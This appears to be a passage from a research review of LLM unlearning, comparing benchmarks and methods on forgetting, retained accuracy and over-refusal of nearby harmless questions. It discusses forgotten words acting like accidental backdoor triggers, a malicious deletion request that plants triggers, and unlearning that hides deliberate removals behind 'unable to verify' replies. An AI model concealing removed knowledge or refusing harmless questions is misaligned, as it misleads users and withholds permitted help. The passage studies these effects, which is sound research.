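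Pairing matches each retain question in training with a forget question in the same form. For example, the question about Usain Bolt's time is paired with one about how many seconds the Challenger flew. The model then has to use the content, not the wording, to decide which one to refuse. Peleg and colleagues write that pairing helps all the methods, but it mostly helps them forget. Without pairing, gradient difference revealed 40 percent of the facts it was meant to forget instead of 4 percent, and its retain score was one point higher. Only JensUn and JensUn++ retained more with pairing, by two to three points.

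JensUn++ also has a smaller safeguard against refusals that carry over from one question to the next. During training, the prompt for a retain question may include a forget question that the model has just refused, and the model must still answer the retain question.

### Unlearning four topics in a row

In the main experiment, Peleg and colleagues unlearned all four topics one after another. The table gives the final results for the Llama model, in percent. A judge model checked the replies to forget questions for gibberish, and people disagreed with it on only 4 of 278 replies.

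| Method | Facts still revealed | Gibberish on forget questions | All retain questions | Tier 0 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95 | 0.4 | 53.2 | 44.0 | 58.0 |
| Gradient difference | 38 | 84.1 | 47.4 | 17.3 | 57.2 |
| NPO | 29 | 25.3 | 43.3 | 24.0 | 58.2 |
| PDU | 33 | 79.6 | 51.8 | 30.7 | 58.5 |
| JensUn | 14 | 77.2 | 50.0 | 25.3 | 58.9 |
| JensUn++ | 3 | 0.0 | 51.6 | 38.7 | 57.8 |

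No method moved MMLU by as much as a point, although gradient difference lost more than half of its correct tier 0 answers.

JensUn++ forgot the most about the target topics and also kept the most of tier 0. Its tier 0 score fell from 44.0 to 38.7 percent, a loss of four questions out of 75. The total excludes the Salem topic, which has no tier 0. Three of the four lost questions were about the shuttle Challenger and one was about Britney Spears's career. The score on Steve Jobs's life outside his illness did not change. With so few questions, the loss could be partly chance.

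The result is less reassuring on other models, with tier 0 accuracy falling by 2.7 points on Qwen3.5-9B and by 9.4 on a small Ministral model. When Peleg and colleagues unlearned the four topics together instead of in sequence, JensUn++ removed every target fact from the Ministral model. But the model's tier 0 accuracy fell from 38.7 to 22.7 percent, lower than with any other method except gradient difference. The overall retain score in this run fell by less than two points and was better than after sequential training. Tier 0 is such a small part of the test that the overall score can improve while accuracy on the questions nearest the forgotten topics falls.

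Some of these losses were refusals, though accuracy alone doesn't show how many. When asked which college friend went to India with Steve Jobs in 1974, the original model correctly named Dan Kottke. After the sequential training, the JensUn++ model answered that it was "unable to verify this information". It still gave correct answers about Jobs's one-dollar salary and what Britney Spears wore in her first video.

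### Whether JensUn's low refusal rate conflicts with SUITE

JensUn lost 19 points on tier 0 in the sequential test. Singh and colleagues, who designed JensUn, had found a much smaller problem in the check described earlier. There, 4.2 percent of replies overall were refusals or garbled text, ranging from 0.5 percent for questions about other space missions to 9.0 percent for questions on topics near the Cod Wars.

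These results are consistent once we account for how far the questions are from the forgotten topic. Singh and colleagues' space questions correspond to SUITE's tiers 1 to 5, and their dataset has nothing on the shuttle Challenger outside the disaster. The narrow training run above, which used JensUn on the same kind of data, kept the original accuracy of 36 percent on unseen questions from tiers 1 to 5 but scored zero on tier 0. Singh and colleagues could therefore have found almost no refusals about Apollo 11 even if their model could no longer say when the Challenger first flew.

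The JensUn model had also trained on those neighbour questions, but this probably isn't the main reason for the low rate. The four-point drop in its retain score, mentioned earlier, was measured on questions it had not trained on.

The two tests also count different things. Singh and colleagues count refusals, so a model that confidently invents an answer passes. SUITE counts correct answers, so a model loses no marks for refusing a question the original model got wrong. The original Llama model got 56 percent of tier 0 wrong. One of those questions was about the material on the Challenger's nose cap, and JensUn++ refused it. A user might well prefer that refusal to a wrong answer, but it is over-refusal by the definition used here, and it doesn't affect the accuracy score. Counting refusals on tier 0 before and after unlearning would be the obvious way to combine the two kinds of test.

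The 9.0 percent on questions near the Cod Wars remains unexplained. Those questions may be closer to their forget set than Apollo 11 is to the Challenger disaster, but the dataset has no distance ratings for them.

### Which retain questions matter most

If a retain set protects mainly what it covers, developers need to know which questions to include. In *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, Chang and Lee (2025) compared groups of retained questions after a model had unlearned particular people or things. They found the largest losses among questions with the same sentence structure as the forget questions, and argue that a question's form may matter more than its subject.

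*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) suggests a possible mechanism. In data like TOFU's, the questions and answers repeat the same phrases, such as "The full name of the author is". During unlearning, the model's loss rose more on these template words than on the names and facts it was supposed to forget. A model that has unlearned the template would have trouble with any question that calls for it, whoever the question is about. This last point is an inference, since the paper is about why forgotten facts come back after further training.

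SUITE gives a different ranking. In its sequential test, every method lost more on tier 0 than on the same-form questions, and JensUn++ lost nothing on the same-form questions. This may be because SUITE's forget set has many wordings of each fact, which leaves less of a template to unlearn. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* recommends this kind of variety. Tier 0 questions are also close to the forget set in two ways, since they usually share both a subject and a name with it.

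*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) instead measures closeness by comparing the model's internal representations of the retained examples with those of the forget set. After unlearning, replies to the closest examples changed most, as judged by word overlap with the original replies, so the paper's method samples nearby examples more often during training. Measuring closeness this way is practical because nobody has to decide in advance whether it depends on form or subject.

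Replacing general text with neighbour questions doesn't always help much. In *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), models trained with a purpose-built neighbour set scored only one to two points higher on neighbour questions, on a scale of 0 to 100, than models trained with Wikipedia text. A larger retain set doesn't necessarily help either. *RA²* (2026) cut its general retain text from 500 passages to 25, showing each one more often, and found no steady decline in MMLU scores.

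Collecting good retain data takes time, which is a problem when people expect quick deletion. *CURaTE* (2026) reports that competing methods needed 6,594 retained examples across four benchmarks, and proposes a method that needs none.

### Facts that belong to both sets

SUITE assumes that each fact is either to be forgotten or to be kept. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) studies documents for which this isn't true. Suppose a newspaper demands the removal of its report on an earthquake in Japan. Wikipedia describes the same earthquake in other words, so the model should lose the newspaper's phrasing but keep the place, date and magnitude.

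The test uses five documents about 120 invented professors, each document written in a different style, such as an interview or a list. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 who appear nowhere else. The task is to unlearn one document. An ideal method would remove its wording and its 12 unique professors, and leave everything else unchanged.

The model should keep the facts about 60 of the 72 professors in the forget set, because those 60 also appear in the remaining documents. A forget loss applied to the whole document trains the model to forget the facts about all 72, while the retain loss trains it to keep those about the 60. The two losses conflict over the same facts, and choosing better neighbours can't resolve that.

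Jeung and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods. Most could remove the document's wording, but they often failed to remove the knowledge unique to it without damaging the shared facts. The test measures knowledge by word overlap, so a lower score on the shared facts could reflect either refusals or wrong answers.

Which facts count as shared also depends on the reason for unlearning. In a copyright case, there is good reason to keep a fact that also appears in a second source, but if the forget set were instructions for making a weapon, there would be reason to remove the second copy too.

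### Who decides where the boundary lies

Benchmark makers decide which questions belong to the forgotten topic, and even they disagree. The older dataset's forget set for the Challenger disaster included a question about which NASA centre was responsible for the shuttle programme. Peleg and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on that dataset, thought it belonged with the retain questions. Other questions don't clearly belong in either set. The Challenger's last flight was the disaster, so a question about when it last flew is about both the shuttle's history and the disaster.

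*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) distinguishes between removing specific facts about something and removing everything about it. A model that refuses to give the year of a shuttle's first flight is damaged if the request was to forget a shuttle disaster, but its refusal is correct if the request was to forget the shuttle itself. Testing cannot establish which reading is right, and a score for over-refusal depends on which one the testers chose.

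People who ask for a removal usually don't supply a forget set, let alone a retain set. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* points out that someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song may not know which documents, quotations and near-copies in the training data it learned the song from. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* starts from an even vaguer request, a single bad reply from the model, and treats finding the relevant data as the main problem. In either case, the developer turns the request into examples and so decides in practice what else the model may lose.

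Peleg and colleagues warn that model providers could also use unlearning to delete information they find inconvenient, for example for political reasons. Users would find this hard to notice. JensUn++ is designed to reuse the wording the model already used for things it could not know, so someone who reads "I am unable to verify this information" can't tell whether the model never knew the answer, lost it by accident or had it removed on purpose.

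## Tests that place a harmless question beside forgotten material

SUITE moves closer to a forgotten topic by changing what a question asks. Other researchers keep the question and its correct answer fixed and add something from the forgotten topic, such as a word, a label or another question. SUITE's question about the Challenger Deep is similar, but the word it shares with the forgotten topic is part of the question itself. These tests measure near-topic utility, or how well a model handles harmless questions asked close to the forgotten topic or in its context.

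Because the question stays the same, any drop in accuracy must come from the added text. It is also easier to agree on what the model should have kept, since an algebra question is clearly not dangerous biology. But extra text can distract even a model that has unlearned nothing.

### A single forgotten word

In a 2024 position paper, Thaker, Hu and colleagues replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with a term common in the WMDP forget set. A question about damage to the facial nerve, for example, might offer the virus that causes COVID-19 as an answer. The change sharply reduced the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same change on nine combinations of unlearning method and retain loss.

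This ought to make the questions slightly easier, because hardly anyone would choose a virus as the effect of nerve damage. The original Zephyr model improved by more than a percentage point, but every unlearned model got worse. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the nine combinations. The retain loss compares the unlearned model's probabilities with the original model's, using either the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) or the squared difference (SD). The last column shows the effect of noise training, a remedy.

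| Method | Hazardous questions | MMLU | MMLU with forgotten word | The same, after noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RMU | 28.2 | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| NPO, KL | 27.2 | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| NPO, SD | 26.2 | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| Preference training towards refusals, KL | 27.1 | 53.7 | 40.8 | 47.1 |
| Preference training towards refusals, SD | 25.9 | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |

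In the worst case, one irrelevant word reduced the model to guessing. Like MMLU itself, the altered test can't register refusals.

Dang and colleagues compare the effect to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker plants a trigger word in the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever the word appears. Unlearning can create such triggers by accident, because training links the words in the forget set to a disrupted internal state, and those words still trigger that state when they appear in a harmless question. The RMU model that answered every question containing a capitalised "Challenger" with gibberish fits this account well.

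They treat the forgotten word as a source of random noise in the model's internal state. More noise makes the output vary more, so RMU should become more fragile as its steering coefficient rises. In their tests, accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as the coefficient increased.

Their remedy, random noise augmentation (RNA), adds a little noise to the original model's states on retained text and trains the unlearned model to match the result. The model should then become less sensitive to small disturbances. With η for the variance of the noise from the forgotten word and ν for that of the added noise, they estimate the probability that the remedy cancels the word's effect as

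1/2 − (1/π) arctan(√(η/ν) / (1 + G))

G measures how much more sensitive the model's loss is to its internal state when the word is present. If the two variances are equal and G is 1, the probability is 0.35. Dang and colleagues say the cancellation holds with high probability, but the formula never gives a probability above one half, so the experiments are better evidence. RNA improved accuracy on the altered questions in all nine cases, recovering between about a fifth and nine tenths of the lost accuracy. It also raised accuracy on the hazardous questions each time, by 0.5 to 3.3 points, and the models relearned hazardous knowledge faster when retrained on it.

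In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) got a different ranking when they drew the inserted word from a list of forgotten terms. RMU fell from 61.0 to 49.7 percent, but NPO barely changed, from 57.5 to 56.8, and gradient ascent improved slightly. They suggest that gradient ascent and NPO make the forgotten terms so unlikely that the model easily rules out the altered option. That explanation doesn't fit Dang and colleagues' results, in which NPO fell more than RMU. The two teams used different training settings and different words, and their figures don't show which of these differences matters.

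NPO's stable score in Hu and colleagues' test shows that the model could still pick the right letter, but it could hardly write a normal answer. Hu and colleagues measured the perplexity of the models' written replies, which is higher when the original model assigns the text a lower probability. On harmless questions with nothing added, it was 1.4 for the original model and 101 for the NPO model.

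### Two questions in one prompt

Some questions belong partly to the forget set and partly to the retain set. Hu and colleagues give the example of whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is botulinum toxin, which is used as a medicine but could also be used as a weapon, so it isn't clear how a model that has unlearned bioweapons should answer. To avoid this ambiguity, Hu and colleagues join a question that is clearly in the forget set with one that is clearly in the retain set. For example, they ask what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised and what a kingdom in another series of novels is called.

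Each reply's score is its word overlap with the original model's answer to the harmless question alone. After NPO had removed the Harry Potter material, the score was 0.30 when the harmless question stood alone and 0.15 when a Harry Potter question came first. For gradient ascent on RWKU's famous people, the corresponding scores were 0.25 and 0.09.

Part of this drop has nothing to do with unlearning. Hu and colleagues don't report the original model's score on the joined questions, but Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) later measured it in *RA²*, using hazardous questions from WMDP. The original model's overlap was only 0.24, compared with 1 by definition on the harmless questions alone. The unlearned models should therefore be compared with 0.24. RMU scored 0.13 and NPO 0.06, so both had lost a good deal, but much less than a comparison with 1 would suggest.

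Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, ask whether a model can treat the two questions differently. They put one retained question and one forget question in the same prompt, in both orders, and define

separability = max(R − F, 0)

R is the average score on the retained questions, and F is the average score on the forget questions. A model that answers both or neither scores zero. The table gives results for TOFU after unlearning two of its invented authors. Every row except the last uses an ordinary retain loss. The utility and forgetting scores come from questions asked one at a time.

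| Method | Utility | Forgetting | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| NPO | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| "I don't know" training with answer preservation | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.28 |

Maximum entropy and answer preservation did best in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, where each question stood alone. When a prompt contained two questions, maximum entropy did little better than gradient difference, because the maximum entropy model tended to answer neither question while the gradient difference model tended to answer both. Answer preservation did better, but its separability fell to 0.15 when the model had to forget ten or twenty authors.

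"I don't know" training also fails when the prompt contains no forgotten material. When Jeung and colleagues asked two questions about authors the model should remember, the model did worse on the second question than on a forget question asked alone. When they asked two forget questions, it revealed the answer to the first more often than when they asked only one. They conclude that the model had learned to handle only one question at a time. A user who asked two harmless questions in one message could therefore get an unnecessary refusal, even if both were far from the forgotten topic.

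Their remedy is to train on prompts that contain both kinds of question, in both orders. In the refusal version, the model learns to answer the harmless question correctly and say "I don't know" to the forget question, which raised separability to 0.55. The maximum entropy version reached only 0.18 and performed poorly when the forget question came first. Both versions still separated the two kinds in prompts with up to eight questions, but on single questions they scored slightly lower on utility and forgetting than the best existing methods.

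### Three near-topic tests on one model

Ling and colleagues used three tests of near-topic utility to compare unlearning methods on hazardous biology and computer security. The first repeats Dang and colleagues' inserted-word test. The second, adapted from SEPS, puts a WMDP question and its answer before an MMLU question and scores only the MMLU answer. The third changes only the label at the top of the prompt, from "general biology" to "biosecurity risk", and the question below it can be on an unrelated subject such as accounting.

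The table gives the Zephyr model's average accuracy, in percent, over ten training runs. Guessing would score 25. RMU-LAT is a version of RMU that also trains the model against disturbances to its internal states, to make the unlearning harder to undo. RA² (retain-anchored attraction) is Ling and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Hazardous biology | MMLU | Forgotten word | Hazardous question first | Biosecurity label |
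|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| Gradient difference | 27.6 | 50.8 | 47.3 | 27.1 | 41.1 |
| JensUn | 25.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 | 24.1 | 31.5 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 50.2 |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 | 42.3 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 56.7 |

RMU lowered the model's MMLU score by less than two points. But when a hazardous question came first, its accuracy fell to 29.5 percent, not far above guessing. The original model lost about two points from the same change. RMU-LAT had the best MMLU score of any unlearned model but one of the worst scores on the mixed prompts.

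The biosecurity label did less damage, but that test probably has only 64 questions, since nearly all its scores from single runs are multiples of 1/64. If so, RA²'s apparent improvement over the original model amounts to about two questions.

JensUn also collapsed on ordinary MMLU questions, so its near-topic scores can't be used to judge the effect of context. It had preserved MMLU performance in Peleg and colleagues' tests on events and people. Differences in the forget data or training settings may explain the contrast. In another of Ling and colleagues' experiments, JensUn forgot too little, barely removing the text of the Harry Potter books.

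In one example, Ling and colleagues asked which pigment makes plants green, and the RMU model correctly answered chlorophyll. When they added a note saying that the prompt was part of a biosecurity review and that no operational instructions were needed, the model's reply began "This is a saaaa". The RA² model still named chlorophyll with the note added. When they asked which blood cells carry oxygen under the same note, the RMU model wrote about people involved in accidents in 2019. The RA² model named red blood cells, but its reply stuttered over some words and broke off mid-sentence.

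RMU usually performs better than it does in these examples. Ling and colleagues also had the models answer 500 questions in writing, each after a hazardous one, and counted degenerate replies, meaning those that were empty, extremely short or highly repetitive. RMU produced none. Its word overlap with the correct answers was 18.1 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 21.0 for RA² and 27.9 for the original model. RMU had lost 35 percent of the original score and RA² 25 percent, a smaller difference between the two than in the multiple-choice test. Every reply from the gradient difference model was degenerate, although the model still scored 50.8 on MMLU.

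Ling and colleagues did not count refusals in any of these tests, so the results don't show how often a user would see "I don't know".

### Where the internal states end up

Ling and colleagues attribute the damage to where unlearning moves the model's internal states. Each layer takes the states from the layer below as input. Methods such as RMU push the states for forget text away from their old values without ensuring that later layers can use the new values. An ordinary MMLU question doesn't activate the features that unlearning has displaced, so the model still answers it. If a hazardous question comes first, it can activate those features and disrupt the model's answer to the harmless question as well.

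To make this precise, they take the state u of one token in the forget text. Around it they define a patch, a flat surface that approximates the states the original model produces on similar retained text. If μ is the average of those states, and N keeps only the part of a vector at right angles to the patch, the squared distance from the patch is

D(u) = ‖N(u − μ)‖²

If a state starts on the patch and training moves it by Δ, its squared distance from the patch becomes ‖NΔ‖². Movement along the patch does not add to this distance.

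Gradient ascent and NPO both move the state in the direction that raises the loss on the old answer fastest, regardless of where the patch lies. RMU moves the state toward a random point, which is almost certainly off the patch. Each Zephyr state has 4,096 numbers, so if the patch had 50 dimensions, about 99 percent of a random step's squared length would be in directions that lead off the patch.

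RA² instead gives each forget state a destination among the retained states. The method has four steps:

1. **Collect anchors.** The researchers run retained Wikipedia text through the model and choose 5,000 widely spaced states from one layer. They keep updating these anchors during training.
2. **Find the nearest ones.** For each token in the forget text, they find the three anchors whose directions are closest to its state, and give each a weight wⱼ that is larger for closer anchors.
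3. **Pull the state towards them.** The forget loss is Σ wⱼ(1 − cos(u, rⱼ)), where rⱼ is an anchor. It falls as the state turns towards the anchors.
4. **Protect retained text.** A retain loss on the next layer keeps the states for retained text close to the original model's.

The hazardous text then produces states similar to those for ordinary text, so later layers can still process them but can no longer recover the old answer.

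Suppose the chosen destination lies within a distance δ of the patch, and a step covers a fraction γ of the way there. If the state was at distance d before the step, its new distance is at most

(1 − γ)d + γδ

If d is 10 and δ is 1, moving halfway leaves the state at a distance of at most 5.5. But this bound applies to a single step taken directly on the state. Real training changes the model's weights, which can also move the state sideways off the patch. Ling and colleagues also assume that the anchors lie near the patch. Their best evidence for the explanation therefore comes from changing the direction in an experiment.

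### Direction against strength

Ling and colleagues reversed the sign of the forget loss, so training pushed the states away from the anchors instead of towards them. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, for this and three other changes to the method.

| Version | Hazardous biology | MMLU | Hazardous question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull towards anchors (standard) | 29.3 | 56.6 | 43.0 |
| Push away from anchors | 29.5 | 57.1 | 24.0 |
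| No forget loss | 64.7 | 58.9 | 55.8 |
| Weaker retain loss | 27.3 | 55.3 | 29.3 |
| 512 anchors instead of 5,000 | 29.7 | 56.6 | 37.7 |

Pulling and pushing away gave about the same forgetting and MMLU scores, but accuracy on mixed prompts fell from 43.0 percent to the level of guessing when pushing replaced pulling. A developer who looked only at the usual two scores, forgetting and MMLU, would slightly prefer pushing away.

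They also tried directions in between, in steps of 30 degrees. In this series, accuracy on mixed prompts was 44.6 percent when training aimed straight at the anchors, about 34 percent at 30 degrees to either side, and between 23 and 26 percent from 90 degrees onwards. MMLU stayed at about 57 percent throughout. At 90 degrees the target is a random direction unrelated to the anchors, much like RMU's, and accuracy was about as poor as with RMU.

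Strength alone can't explain this pattern. When Ling and colleagues cut the push to a third of its standard strength, the model still forgot, and its accuracy on mixed prompts remained low at 26.7 percent. But strength also matters when the direction is good. Increasing the pull by a third lowered average accuracy on hazardous questions from 30.6 to 28.1 percent and accuracy on mixed prompts from 44.6 to 32.6 percent. That last figure was only seven points higher than for a push that produced the same amount of forgetting. The standard version in the table had forgotten about as much and still scored 43.0 percent, so we can't tell from these single runs how quickly the advantage shrinks.

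The retain loss also had a large effect. Reducing its weight from 260 to 80 lowered the score on mixed prompts by 13.7 points, but the MMLU score by only 1.3. A good target seems insufficient unless training also keeps the later layers stable.

### The damage that remains

Models unlearned with RA² still lose about a quarter of their original accuracy when a hazardous question comes first. On Qwen3-8B, a newer model, accuracy on mixed prompts fell from 73.0 to 50.6 percent, a loss of 31 percent, compared with 39 percent for RMU. Accuracy on MMLU also fell, from 72.9 to 66.6 percent. Ling and colleagues tested only models with seven or eight billion weights, and say that larger ones may need more anchors or anchors that adapt better.

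One result doesn't fit their explanation well. When they tuned NPO separately, it scored 45.3 percent on mixed prompts, against 42.2 for RA² in the main comparison, with about the same forgetting. NPO's MMLU score was 54.2, about two points lower than RA²'s. By their analysis, NPO has no suitable destination, yet it did slightly better on mixed prompts than the method that provides one. Careful tuning can apparently avoid much of the damage in some other way. Adding the anchors and RA²'s retain loss to NPO raised its accuracy on mixed prompts to 49.1 percent and its MMLU score to 57.3, the best combination they report at this level of forgetting.

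RA² improved results on mixed prompts without restoring the hazardous knowledge. When a harmless question came before a hazardous one, the RA² model answered 29.6 percent of the hazardous biology questions correctly, about the same as without the harmless question. When it answered harmless questions in a hazardous context, its answers were also closer than those of the other unlearned models to the answers of a model trained on data with hazardous biology filtered out.

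### Limiting where forgetting applies

If forgotten words can act as triggers, someone could create triggers deliberately. Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, consider a malicious user who submits a deletion request full of common, harmless words. The model learns to associate those words with forgetting, and may then produce "I don't know" responses or invented answers when other people use them. To help confine forgetting to the requested material, they add a term to the training objective. This needs no extra data processing and works with existing fine-tuning methods.

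Another approach puts the forgetting behind a gate that opens only for forget queries. *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes GRUN, which adds small modules at several layers of the model. Each module has a gate with a value between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). A gate loss trains the gates to open for forget data and close for retained data.

Some gates learn to open for forget data and close for retained data without the dedicated loss. With gradient difference, the gate at layer 25 had an average value of 0.99 on forget data and 0.08 on retained data, and the gate at layer 31 did about as well. But with NPO, all the gates stayed open for both kinds of data unless the researchers included the gate loss. They suspect that forgetting dominates early in training, as Singh and colleagues found with the Kullback-Leibler loss. If a gate is open on a retained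 question, the forgetting module can disrupt the answer.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that changes the model's internal states while it is answering, but only if the prompt's similarity to the forget set passes a threshold. The method also divides the forget set into clusters, so that a prompt about one forgotten subject activates only the changes for that subject.

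A gate should work well when a harmless question has little in common with the forget set. Whether it helps is less clear when both kinds of question appear in the same prompt, because the forget question may open the gate for the harmless one too. Jeung and colleagues cite Thaker and colleagues, who found this kind of failure on TOFU. The method that failed uses a classifier to recognise forget prompts and then corrupts the model's input, and it couldn't separate a retained question from a forget question beside it. To protect the harmless question, a gate would have to judge each part of the prompt separately.

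## Experiments that vary how strongly a model is made to forget

Most of the comparisons above use one setting per method. Researchers draw a trade-off curve by training the same model many times at different unlearning strengths and plotting each run as a point, with forgetting on one axis and retained ability on the other. The best runs form the Pareto front, meaning that no other run beats them on one axis without doing worse on the other.

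### Reading a trade-off curve

A curve lets researchers compare two methods at the same amount of forgetting. Peleg and colleagues varied the learning rate for the Challenger topic. At a learning rate of one millionth, the model unlearned with gradient difference revealed none of the facts and scored 39.7 percent on retained questions. The JensUn++ model scored 51.1 percent, the same as the original model, but still revealed 96 percent of the facts. Because it had forgotten so little, the 11-point gap does not show that JensUn++ does less damage.

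It is fairer to compare runs that revealed 4 percent. In those runs, JensUn++ scored 49.5 percent, and gradient difference scored 45.2 percent with a lower learning rate and a doubled retain weight. JensUn++ is still ahead, but by about four points instead of 11.

Differences of two points on these curves may be due to chance. As the learning rate for JensUn rose from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁶, its retained score went from 46.3% to 48.8% to 47.2%, and there is no obvious reason for a peak in the middle.

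### Gradual loss and sudden collapse

The table shows part of the sweep, which used the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. All scores are percentages. The win rate compares the unlearned model's everyday answers with the original model's, so 50 means they are equally good.

| Method | Learning rate (millionths) | Facts revealed | Retained questions | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 100 | 51.1 | 58.0 | – |
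| Gradient difference | 0.3 | 40 | 45.8 | 57.4 | 50.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.5 | 0 | 41.4 | 56.6 | 48.4 |
| Gradient difference | 1 | 0 | 39.7 | 55.7 | 43.4 |
| NPO | 5 | 44 | 34.6 | 56.2 | 44.9 |
| NPO | 10 | 16 | 30.2 | 55.0 | 31.5 |
| NPO | 20 | 4 | 29.4 | 54.0 | 9.4 |
| RMU | 30 | 96 | 50.5 | 57.7 | 47.0 |
| RMU | 100 | 96 | 47.8 | 50.5 | 37.4 |
| RMU | 300 | 76 | 18.8 | 23.5 | 3.6 |
| JensUn++ | 1 | 96 | 51.1 | 57.9 | 47.5 |
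| JensUn++ | 2 | 4 | 49.5 | 57.9 | 48.0 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 0 | 48.2 | 57.0 | 47.5 |

With gradient difference, the model got worse gradually as unlearning got stronger. With NPO, its everyday answers collapsed, while its MMLU score fell by only about two points. Most of the NPO model's loss of retained knowledge had already happened at the weakest setting, and the sweep doesn't go low enough to show where that loss began.

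With RMU, the model's scores collapsed on every measure as the learning rate rose from 100 to 300 millionths, yet the model still revealed three quarters of the facts it was meant to forget. With JensUn++, forgetting increased suddenly instead. Doubling the learning rate from one to two millionths removed nearly all the leaks and lowered retained accuracy by less than two points.

The retained score is an average over questions at every distance from the disaster, so the sweep can't show what happened to tier 0, the questions about the shuttle itself. Tier 0 had the greatest losses in the earlier tests.

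Changing the loss weights can give a different result from changing the learning rate. With JensUn++ at a learning rate of one millionth, the small Ministral model still revealed 12 percent of the facts it was meant to forget and scored 57.2 percent on retained questions, compared with 58.5 percent for the original model. Doubling the learning rate removed the remaining leaks but lowered the retained score to 49.4 percent. Raising the weight on the forget loss from 0.33 to 2 also removed them, with a retained score of 54.2 percent. "Stronger" unlearning can therefore refer to different changes that produce quite different models.

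A badly chosen weight can also make both scores worse. When Peleg and colleagues raised NPO's retain weight from 0.5 to 3, retained accuracy rose from 17.8 to 39.8 percent and the share of facts revealed fell from 20 to 12 percent. Raising the weight further to 5 added one more point of retained accuracy, but the share of facts revealed rose back to 20 percent.

Singh and colleagues ran similar sweeps on their five historical events. In the version of JensUn with the Kullback-Leibler loss, tripling the learning rate cut the share of facts revealed from 66 to 1 percent. Accuracy on the retained questions fell from 48.1 to 22.1 percent, but MMLU fell only from 58.8 to 57.2. The model had trained on the retained questions used in this sweep, so the method failed to preserve even the answers it was trained to keep.

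The same choice of questions makes gradient difference look better than it is, as it did with NPO in Peleg and colleagues' narrow training run. Gradient difference scored up to 84.4 percent on these questions, compared with 52.6 percent for the original model.

JensUn again had a sharp threshold. The model revealed at most 2 percent of the facts at retain weights from 0.5 to 2, but 38 percent at a weight of 3. Retained accuracy stayed between 48.8 and 50.3 percent at weights from 0.5 to 5, so accepting the leaks would have improved it very little.

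With RMU, stronger unlearning eventually stopped reducing the share of facts the model revealed. Raising the learning rate from 7×10⁻⁵ to 1×10⁻⁴ changed that share from 12 to 14 percent, while the win rate fell from 0.38 to 0.20.

A method's curve also depends on the training data, which made a larger difference than many of these settings. Singh and colleagues used NPO to make two models forget the events, with the same learning rate for both. They trained the first on a single wording of each question, and the second on five extra wordings with fewer passes. The first model revealed 3 percent of the facts and the second 6 percent. On retained questions that neither had trained on, the first scored 14.1 percent and the second 44.8 percent.

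### The breadth of the forget request

Unlearning is also stronger, in another sense, when the request covers more facts. Developers may want to remove more facts because a model can work out a forgotten fact from others it still knows. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley in the Harry Potter books. A model that has forgotten that they are siblings can infer it if it still knows that Arthur Weasley is their father.

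Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UIPE*, tested whether removing such supporting facts helps. They invented 12 people with ten attributes each and wrote two question-answer pairs for every attribute. One pair might state that a patient has diabetes, and the other that he needs regular insulin. They trained a Llama 2 model on all the pairs, then used gradient ascent to unlearn either the target facts alone or the target and supporting facts together. Unlearning both removed the target facts more thoroughly, with comparable utility.

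The small loss of utility is only weak reassurance, because *UIPE* measures utility in this experiment only on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions and is unrelated to the invented people. Doubling the forget set probably also doubled the number of training steps per pass, so some of the extra forgetting may come from the longer training.

Wang, Niu and colleagues tested much larger models and did ask about nearby facts. They chose 100 target facts about Harry Potter and searched each model for chains of other facts from which it could recover the targets. They then removed the targets alone, with every supporting fact they had found, or with a selection of those supporting facts. The table gives the results for gradient ascent, in percent.

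| Model and facts removed | Routes to the targets weakened | Nearby answers unchanged | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31 billion weights), none | 0 | 100 | 76.0 | 81.4 |
| Targets only | 55.2 | 88.8 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| All supporting facts | 100 | 0 | 73.8 | 0 |
| Selected supporting facts | 69.0 | 90.5 | 75.6 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3.5 (27 billion weights), none | 0 | 100 | 81.8 | 90.0 |
| Targets only | 79.9 | 88.5 | 81.6 | 89.4 |
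| All supporting facts | 96.3 | 70.7 | 81.4 | 87.4 |
| Selected supporting facts | 92.6 | 74.5 | 81.2 | 88.6 |

The nearby answers concern facts within three links of a target in a map of who is related to whom, excluding the supporting facts. The questions include "Unknown" as an option, so a model that starts choosing it where it used to answer correctly loses points, just as it would for a new wrong answer. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

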